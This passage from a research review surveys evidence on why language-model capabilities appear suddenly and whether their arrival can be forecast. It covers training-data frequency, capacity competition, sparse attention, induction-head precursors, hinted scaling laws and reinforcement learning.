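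Training several copies of a model is the only direct way to check for chance. If one in ten copies of a given size learns a skill, a developer needs to train 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can afford this for small models but not for the largest. A single failure at a large size is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot learn the skill, and the next training run could succeed at the same size.

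## What in the training data makes a capability arrive suddenly?

Some jumps still appear when the score is continuous and repeat across training runs, so neither scoring nor luck can explain them. Experiments with controlled training data suggest two causes. A model may have no capacity to spare for a skill until it has learned more valuable things, or the skill may depend on a few tokens the model has trouble finding.

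### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented 320,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model could do better than guessing only by memorising these details. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture. The mixing ratio was the share of training tokens that came from the biographies.

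The experiment covered four ratios from 0.1 to 0.4, with models of 14 to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens at each ratio. The smaller models recalled almost nothing. Recall rose quickly to more than 60% above a critical size, which was smaller at higher ratios.

Raising the ratio at a fixed size had a similar effect. At ratios up to 0.2, models with 70 million parameters did no better than guessing. They recalled 7% of the facts at a ratio of 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45, with little difference between random seeds. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, went from recalling almost none of the facts at 0.3 to 80% at 0.4.

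Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but in short runs that varied only the ratio. Their evidence for a jump with model size comes only from models of up to 410 million parameters. The jump also appears in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring is not the cause.

Longer training barely helped. At a ratio of 0.2, a 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero recall after its run was extended to 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. This is a problem for the quanta theory's arrival formula, which predicts that a model learns a skill once it has seen enough examples. The formula can hold only if the model also has spare capacity.

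### Competition for capacity

The model did have room for the biographies. The five facts about each person come to about 46 bits, or about 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. An earlier estimate is that models can store about two bits per parameter, which would let a 70-million-parameter model hold about 140 million bits.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing training to packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most per kilogram. A model that minimises its average loss should use each unit of capacity on the data where it lowers that loss most. They call this reduction the marginal value of the data.

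Suppose that a model with capacity M, trained only on web text, has a loss of A/M^α above the floor. One more bit then lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. The biographies are different. Every fact in them is equally common, so each bit spent on them is worth the same amount, p, until the model has stored them all. If r is the mixing ratio, the biographies become worth learning when

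$$r\,p = (1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Below this size, the model should spend all its capacity on web text. Above it, every additional bit should go to the biographies until none are left to learn. For small r, the critical ratio is therefore

$$r_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The number of training tokens does not appear in this formula, which is why more training can't rescue a model that is too small.

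The quanta theory gives the same relationship, because the frequency of the rarest skill a model learns is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power α+1. The two cases differ in how the frequencies are distributed. When the frequencies are heavy-tailed, each skill has its own critical size, so average performance improves smoothly as models grow. By contrast, the biographies all share one critical size, so a model learns them together.

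The knapsack argument also implies how steeply recall should rise. If the facts need as much capacity as the model had when it began to learn them, recall goes from 10% to 90% as the model grows 1.7-fold, which takes about 3 times the compute if the training text grows in proportion. The rise takes more than a tenfold increase in compute only if the facts need more than about 3.7 times that initial capacity. The specialist facts of a single field probably need far less than that in a large model, so whether the model learns them suddenly should depend mostly on whether they are about equally common.

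### Wikipedia facts and reasoning

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some much more common than others, and found the rarest group that a model of each size could recall reliably. This threshold frequency fell as the 1.15th power of model size. The predicted exponent was 1.28, based on how fast the loss on web text fell as models grew. Gu and colleagues measured this law for the frequency of facts, but they derived the law for the mixing ratio without measuring it.

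Based on the measured exponent, learning a fact that is ten times rarer takes a model 7.4 times larger. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, this takes about 54 times the compute, compared with 100 times under the arrival formula.

Real facts followed the law less closely. Gu and colleagues tested models on some 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, using monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages to approximate frequency. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly following a power law, but the slope differed between families. When they fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

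They also tested reasoning. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy on new problems jumped as either model size or mixing ratio increased. One model reached 60% after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a procedure. On another task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% with fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. Both procedures are very simple, but the results show that a model can learn one from a tiny amount of distinct text.

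*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) provides the evidence from the largest models, using questions that ask a model to compare two entities. The OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters learned only a shortcut based on position. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after 400 billion. Both had used about 8 × 10²² FLOP by then, though two models are too few to establish a compute threshold. The paper's explanation is that natural text contains few such comparisons and the smaller models lack the capacity to learn from them.

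### Crossing the threshold without more compute

In the knapsack argument, learning a fact depends on how often it appears in the whole training mixture, which a developer can change without changing the model. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million of them. Gu and colleagues then removed 44% of the biographies, leaving about 720,000, and repeated the rest more often to keep their share at 20%. Recall rose to 40%. When they removed only 37.5%, leaving 800,000, recall was 1%.

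Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they restated facts from Wikipedia biographies as short entries of name, birth date and occupation, which fit more repetitions of the facts into the same number of tokens. Adding entries totaling 30% of the original biographies' length increased the number of facts learned 20-fold. A capability could therefore appear because a developer condensed or rewrote part of the training data, without any increase in compute.

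### Can small trial models give a warning?

Developers often choose a data mixture by training small models first. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's score on a narrow source may be of little or no use for predicting a larger model's score. Below the threshold, the score is flat, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Other results are more encouraging. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that all data sources share basic skills but that each also has its own heavy tail of specialised skills, which compete for capacity. The loss on one source then depends on the weights of all the others in the mixture. Dai and Zheng fitted a scaling law based on this assumption to some of 64 billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. It predicted the losses of the rest with an average error of 1.5%. Fits to models with 122 and 200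 million parameters also identified good mixtures for models with 1 billion and 700 million.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), two of whom had worked on the biography experiments, applied a similar law at a much larger scale in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. They fitted it to models with up to 7 billion total parameters and used it to choose a successful data mixture for one with 55 billion.

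The two sets of results are compatible because the mixture laws predict performance averaged over a whole source or benchmark, not performance on each skill. A source such as GitHub contains skills that appear at very different frequencies, so its average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill abruptly. Gu and colleagues likewise expect jumps to be less visible in varied data but still to affect individual facts and procedures. A developer could therefore use small models to forecast the loss on code quite well and still have no warning that the next model will be able to write a particular kind of exploit.

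### Finding the few tokens that matter

Attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention layers, help explain some of the sudden gains in ability that a model makes partway through training. Capacity can't explain such gains because the model's size stays fixed during training. A head's pattern is sparse if it gives nearly all its weight to a few earlier tokens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines this question in the Pythia models. In one test, a model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and must supply the missing token. All ten copies of the 160-million-parameter model and all ten of the 410-million-parameter model learned to do this, with the larger model learning earlier on average. Some copies of smaller models never learned. The probability of the correct token stayed very low,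 then rose sharply between two consecutive saved checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

The researchers then took the checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced only the attention weights of selected heads with those from just after it. Changing the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the ability. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying. Apparently, the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task and only failed to attend to the right tokens.

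This is strong evidence about the cause because it comes from an intervention, not just a coincidence in timing. It does not provide a forecast, since the replacement weights come from a model that already has the ability. The skills were also elementary, and models learned different examples of the same task at different times, so scores on a benchmark with many questions would rise more smoothly than scores on any single question.

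### Smooth learning, sudden learning or none

The same researchers used artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one task, the model sees successive rows of cells. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, and the model must work out from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. Longer rows leave the rules unchanged but give the model more positions to search. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with longer ones it stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right cells, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

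In the other task, each output digit depends on whether certain input digits contain an odd or even number of 1s. With 8 input digits, models learned every version. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on a single digit or on all of them. The hardest versions depended on about half the digits, so suddenness does not simply increase with sparsity. This is probably because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 digits out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one.

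*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why progress stalls first and then accelerates. In their simplest model, one token out of T determines the answer. Attention starts out evenly spread, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of the weight, and the part of the network that computes the answer learns slowly. Attention can't improve until that part has learned something. Once both begin to improve, they speed each other up, much as the two adjustable numbers do in Nam and colleagues' learner.

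The length of the stall is roughly proportional to T, and repeating the relevant token within the text shortens the stall. Ordinary small transformers behaved similarly, though with different exponents. On a task that required looking up one of several pairs in the context, doubling the number of pairs made the stall nearly five times as long. Repetition made learning up to four times faster, but too much of it taught the models shortcuts that failed on varied data. Zucchet and colleagues say it is unclear whether the jumps reported in large models have this cause.

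These jumps all happen during training, whereas developers usually compare finished models. But if larger models reach the jump earlier in training, only models above a certain size will reach it before training ends. Finished models on either side of that size would then differ sharply, apart from the effects of chance.

### When separate facts connect

Brill used percolation theory to describe the whole training distribution. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used the theory in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* to predict when a model begins to generalise. They created an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties suit which things, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. It had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes.

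A small transformer learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. Around step 1,000, it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects. Its ability to unscramble sentences improved soon afterwards, apparently because that task relies on the same rules. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which things, and reached 30 to 35% accuracy. Memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20%, so it must have inferred some pairs it had not seen.

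To explain this last stage, Lubana and colleagues draw a link between a thing and a property whenever the text pairs them. If men and lawyers share some properties, a model can use the fact that a man can walk to infer that a lawyer can too. These chains of inference are short when there are few links, but past a critical number of links, one large cluster connects much of the class. The formula for this number is the square root of the number of possible pairs, which gives about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs for a class with 90 things and 1,800 properties.

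Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the training needed before the model starts to generalise. That prediction held for matching descriptions to things, but the training needed for unscrambling sentences about those descriptions grew as the 1.5th power of the number of properties. Quadrupling them would therefore require eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. A forecaster who relied on the theory would have expected the unscrambling ability far too early, even though every rule of the language was known.

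The theory also predicts a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump, because the large cluster grows steadily once it has formed. If so, testers would have some time to react after the first signs. But a model past the bend accepts combinations that its training text never contained, so removing a dangerous combination from that text may not keep the model from working it out.

### Four properties and the shapes they predict

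Frequency in the training data is the best-supported cause of delay. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on the same text and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites several studies that link recall to either model size or frequency, but none that combines the two in one predictive formula. Gu and colleagues' threshold law comes close, but it predicts which facts a model will learn, not how steeply its recall will rise.

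The number of component skills is the least settled of the four. Okawa and colleagues found that combining skills made gains steeper, while Arora and Goyal's theory favours slow improvement. Researchers also have no agreed way to count the components of a real capability, but they can estimate frequency and concentration from the training text.

| Property of the data | Predicted shape | Strength of evidence |
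|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the skill | Rarer skills arrive later; rarity alone need not make the rise steeper | Strong for the delay, including tests on open models; weak for the shape |
| Concentration in one source | Sudden if the source holds many facts of about equal frequency; smooth if their frequencies vary widely | Strong in controlled tests, up to 410 million parameters for model size; indirect for natural text |
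| Number of component skills | Sudden if the components arrive close together; gradual if they are spread out | Weak: small artificial tasks, and theories that disagree |
| Sparsity of the dependency | A long flat stretch and then a jump, especially in long contexts; dependencies of medium sparsity may never be learned | Strong for cause in models up to 410 million parameters; untested for complex abilities |

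## Has a capability's arrival been forecast before it appeared?

Most of the evidence so far comes from explaining gains that researchers had already seen. Forecasting a gain is a harder test, because anyone can fit a curve to finished results. A forecast deserves more trust if it concerns a specific capability, uses only information available beforehand and comes early enough to act on. It deserves the most trust if the forecaster committed to it before seeing the result.

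### When a copying circuit forms

The most detailed attempts at such a forecast concern induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head gives weight to the token that followed the first "Marie" and so raises the probability of "Curie". These heads form abruptly, early in pretraining.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict when the heads form from two settings that a developer chooses before training. The batch size B is the number of passages the model processes between updates to its parameters, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each passage. Using 29 small models of their own and six Pythia models, they estimated that the heads begin to form after U updates, where

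$$U = \frac{570{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size made the heads appear after 23% fewer updates, but each update used twice as much text, so the model trained on 55% more text before they appeared.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by batch size and context size, and those two sizes enter both the predicted and observed numbers. In a harder test, they fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

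They also trained models with three random seeds at each of six settings. At two of these settings, the formula comes within about 5% of the average of the three runs. The worst miss is at batch size 16 and context size 2,048, where it predicts fewer than 2,000 updates but the heads formed after about 2,900. Differences between seeds can't explain this miss, since the three runs differed by only about 2%.

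When Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of passages that contained repeated pairs of tokens, the heads became stronger or weaker, but the timing of their formation did not change significantly. However, repetition did determine whether the heads formed at all. In text generated from the statistics of real word pairs, the researchers controlled how often a token reappeared and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. As with the critical mixing ratio for memorising biographies, a measurable property of the text separates models that gain an ability from models that don't.

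Aoyama and colleagues fitted all of this to finished runs. Howe's later measurements of the Pythia models, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), allow a rough check. The formula implies that the heads start to form after about 400 updates, but Howe found almost no sign of them at update 512. They were strong by the next saved checkpoint, at update 1,000. The formula's prediction was therefore at least a fifth too early, even though these models were among those used to fit it.

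Knowing when the heads form is also not enough to predict when a model will succeed at a particular task. In the copying test from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the timing varied with a Pythia model's size and random seed as well, and the formula includes neither.

### A stable order of skills

If models learn skills in a consistent order, the order in an older model could help predict the order in a newer one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests for a consistent order using 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested training checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

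The models learned the skills in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings, then translation and factual knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic near the end. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on much more code. If a skill's frequency in the training data alone set the order, as in the simplest quanta theory, one might expect these two models to differ more. Either the skills were about equally common in both mixtures, or the order depends largely on difficulty and prerequisites.

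Part of the agreement arose because the researchers counted every task a model never learned as arriving last, which made two models that failed at the same hard tasks look more alike. When they instead recorded when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Prerequisites were also a less reliable guide than the theory suggests. In 22 of 76 cases, the combined task arrived before at least one of its components.

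The researchers then tried to predict the whole learning curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks. They averaged the model's internal activations on each task and looked for tasks with similar averages, assuming these would have similar learning curves. The predicted curves had an average squared correlation with the real ones of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and were wrong by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the error rose to between 19 and 32 points. The squared correlation often stayed high, because a predicted curve can be too high or too low and still correlate well with the real one if it has the right shape.

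This is more a reconstruction than a forecast. It needs the other tasks' learning curves over the same period, and it takes activations only from prompts the model answered correctly, so it can't work for an ability the model doesn't have yet. The stable order could support a forecast, for example by raising an alarm when a model learns the skills that came just before a dangerous one in an earlier model, but the researchers did not test this.

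### An early sign inside the model

Howe tried to forecast an ability during a training run from an earlier change in the same model. An induction head relies on a simpler head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. The simpler head forms first, so it can act as a precursor.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings and different random seeds. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only the settings, so it would give the same prediction for all 30 runs. The precursor's timing predicted the order in which copying appeared across the runs almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to arrival. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change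 as it happened.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained another 15 models that could not learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them triggered the alarm.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. The rule forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

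The simple rule failed in a third language, which Howe built to break it. Attending to the previous token improved predictions in this language even without copying, so the precursor formed for a different reason. The simple rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs where copying could not develop, while a stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement in copying itself, gave none. In the 10 runs where copying did develop, the stricter rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

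The fixed delay was fragile too. Halving either the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and copying. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time copying took to appear. Howe therefore switched to a ratio, forecasting that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This forecast was right in all 5 new runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

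The ratio works across more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the forecast arrival is between about step 6,100 and step 7,500. This window is about four-fifths as wide as the range of arrival times in the original 30 runs.

Howe's blind tests are the best evidence that anyone has forecast an ability's arrival, but they concern one known circuit in very small models. In public models with up to 1 billion parameters, Howe could confirm only that the precursor came first. For example, after 1 billion training tokens, one OLMo-2 model had the precursor but could not yet copy, and the next saved checkpoint was at 21 billion. On a separate set of algorithmic tasks, none of the warning signals Howe tried could keep false alarms to 5%.

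Howe also notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models usually train each one only once, so they have no blocked versions for measuring false alarms. The rule uses no statistics of the training text, so its success doesn't support either family of theories about data structure.

### Counting facts in the training text

Researchers have used data statistics to study factual recall for longer than any other capability. *Predictable Confabulations* reviews the older work. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject, and Mallen and colleagues found that models could reliably recall facts only about popular subjects. Christoph and colleagues later measured how recall varied with the number of times each fact had appeared so far in training. They counted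 a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence, even if the sentence did not state the relation between them.

*Predictable Confabulations* combines frequency with model size. The researchers asked 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. They had no access to the training text, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic, S, to approximate its frequency. With P as the number of parameters in billions, the best fit was

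$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in scores.

By this formula, raising the score on a topic from 10% to 90% takes more than 900 times as many parameters. That is a very smooth gain, though an average over many references could hide a sudden gain on each one. A topic with a tenth as many publications needs only about twice the parameters to reach the same score, whereas Gu and colleagues found that a fact ten times rarer needs a model 7.4 times larger. The difference is probably because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones, so the number of papers grows much faster than the number of times each fact appears.

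The researchers fitted the formula to all 16 models at once, so they have not yet used it to forecast a new one. The formula also covers only recall. The number of publications on a branch of virology might help to estimate what a model knows about it, but not whether the model can plan an experiment.

### Extrapolating scores without the data

The main alternative ignores the structure of the data and extrapolates trends from smaller models. It predicts average loss very well. The Marin community, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi using a single recipe and increasing amounts of compute. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team published a forecast before training the largest model, which used 10²³ FLOP, and predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs with 300 times less compute.

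Even here, accuracy depends on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a standard Chinchilla-style formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. But the fit used only models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* has an average error of 2.0 points, but it too relies on scores already observed on the task. Such methods can track an ability once it has appeared, but they can't predict when it will appear.

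*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) was an early attempt to predict when a capability will appear. Models fine-tuned on examples of a task can succeed at it at a smaller scale than models that aren't. The researchers measured how this scale changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate the scale at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could predict this using models trained with a quarter of the compute the ability required. At the recent growth rate of training compute, that gives about ten months' warning.

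The most accurate recent method makes the test easier instead of changing the model. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution to each problem, either its opening or the whole text with some of the words hidden. Small Delphi models solved at most 2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without help. With half the words of the solution visible, all but the very smallest scored above 7%. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in both compute and the amount of help, roughly

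$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma\left(b_1 \log_{10} C + b_2 H + b_3\right)$$

where C is now training compute and H is the size of the hint. In this formula a larger hint has the same effect as a fixed multiple of compute. Forecasters can fit the curve to small models with hints, then set H to zero and C to the compute of a large model. The full version adds upper and lower limits on accuracy.

Across three benchmarks and several model families, hints cut the median error in forecasting the largest model's score from 21 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, ordinary extrapolation from two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on competition mathematics for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

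For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger form of help, in which a second model that could see the solution influenced each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. The larger model used a thousand times as much compute as the 10²⁰ FLOP limit, a gap equal to more than four years of growth at the recent rate. Averaging over several random seeds reduced the mean error across their Delphi forecasts to 3.3 points, from 10.2 with one seed at each size.

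Lourie and colleagues found that most tasks did not scale predictably, but allowed that better techniques might overcome the problem. These results suggest they were right. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of their curve after examining all the models, including the large ones whose scores they then predicted, so their predictions could be less accurate in a blind test.

Dangerous capabilities would be harder to test this way because the method needs a correct worked solution to every problem. Testers would have to produce dangerous material such as attack plans or laboratory protocols. For long tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this.

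### Which target has anyone reached?

| Attempt | What it predicted | Information used | How far ahead | Fixed before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi team | Final loss | Loss of smaller models | 300 times the compute | Yes |
| Howe | Arrival of copying in one run | Precursor in the same run | About 15% of the time to arrival | Yes, in three tests |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Start of induction heads | Batch and context size | Before training, in principle | No |
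| *What do Language Models Learn and When?* | Learning curves of combined tasks | Other tasks' curves and internal activations | None | No |
| *Predictable Confabulations* | Recall by topic | Model size and number of publications | None | No |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy | Small models' scores with hints | 1,000 times the compute in the main Delphi forecast, and more in others | No |

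Forecasters have come closer to predicting the overall loss than either of the other two targets. The Delphi team predicted it accurately at 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, by extending a measured trend. Nobody has yet derived the scaling exponent of a model that large from its training text.

Only Howe's forecasts of a capability's arrival have passed blind tests. They predicted when copying would appear during the training of two-layer models, not the model size at which it would become possible. The forecasts with hints covered much larger models, but were made in retrospect. None of these attempts concerned a dangerous capability, although researchers have measured trends in several such capabilities.

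Nobody has shown in advance how steeply a capability would rise. The hinted formula implies a steepness, since one of its parameters sets how fast accuracy grows with compute. But the largest Delphi model solved only about a quarter of the problems, so most of the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy would occur in models larger than any in the series.

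## Do forecasts from pretraining data survive later training and repeated attempts?

A forecast based on pretraining data could be accurate for the pretrained model but not for the model people use. The theories discussed so far describe a model that learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. They also give trained models tools, more time to reason and repeated attempts at the same question.

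### Learning from its own attempts

Most of this research studies training in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model tries each problem several times, often 8 or 16. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

The model thus produces its own training text. How much it learns about a skill depends on its current success rate, and no longer directly on how often the skill occurs in a corpus. If every attempt in a group fails, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of 16-attempt groups contain at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, only about one group in 600 does.

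### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, R, as reinforcement-learning compute, C, increased:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half of the gain has been reached, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one mathematics run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

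The ceiling depended on much more than the data. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so extra computation per question changes what training can achieve. The forecast extrapolated only twofold and was tested on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The fits usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when a new ability might first appear.

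The steepness of the curve, B, matters more for warning time. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best recipe, which gives a factor of about nine. This adds little to total compute if reinforcement learning is a small part of training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying that share by nine would raise total compute by only 29%, so the gain would look almost vertical on a chart of total training compute.

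Pretraining does help predict these curves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked puzzles and then applied reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher success rates after reinforcement learning (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude), and models that had seen more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

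A test score taken before reinforcement learning can be a much worse guide to the score afterward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of one OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, the best runs from the two checkpoints reached 8.5% and 55%. Rewarding correct answers barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining but worked well on later ones. On checkpoints from after the developers had switched to a curated mixture of text, even random rewards produced large gains in some runs.

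In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of what such scores don't measure. Success after many attempts depends on coverage, which is whether the model gives enough probability to good answers, including rare ones. The average loss can keep improving while coverage gets worse, and this happened when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task.

Outside mathematics, the curves are less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the curves' predictive accuracy varied with the training mixture and the subject being tested. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents in two video games. Average scores extrapolated poorly, but a rating based on which agent did better in each game extrapolated well over a hundredfold increase in compute.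 But they argue that scaling laws will not exist for every environment.

### From zero to solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of sudden learning. They turned an old puzzle game into a new programming language, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. They then rewarded programs for the share of test cases passed, and later switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

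The same model either kept scoring zero on a set of problems or mastered them, depending on how the researchers designed the reward. No statistic of the pretraining corpus describes that design choice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle, a lack of correct attempts to reinforce, and proposes a curriculum to overcome it.

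Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for an early sign of such jumps in a mathematics model. The model's uncertainty about the next token was more concentrated in the first fifth of its failed answers when it would soon solve the problem than when the problem stayed unsolved. But the solved and unsolved labels are noisy, so many of these jumps may have been luck. In one set of runs, with 64 attempts per problem, an average of 120 problems changed from unsolved to solved, while 116 changed from solved to unsolved.

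Some capabilities improve suddenly without the model learning a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes single steps more reliable until the model can complete long chains of them, much as in the earlier example of a 50-step attack.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that such training adds nothing new. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models scored higher at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k =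 128.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable and often narrows their range, while imitating a stronger model can add new abilities.

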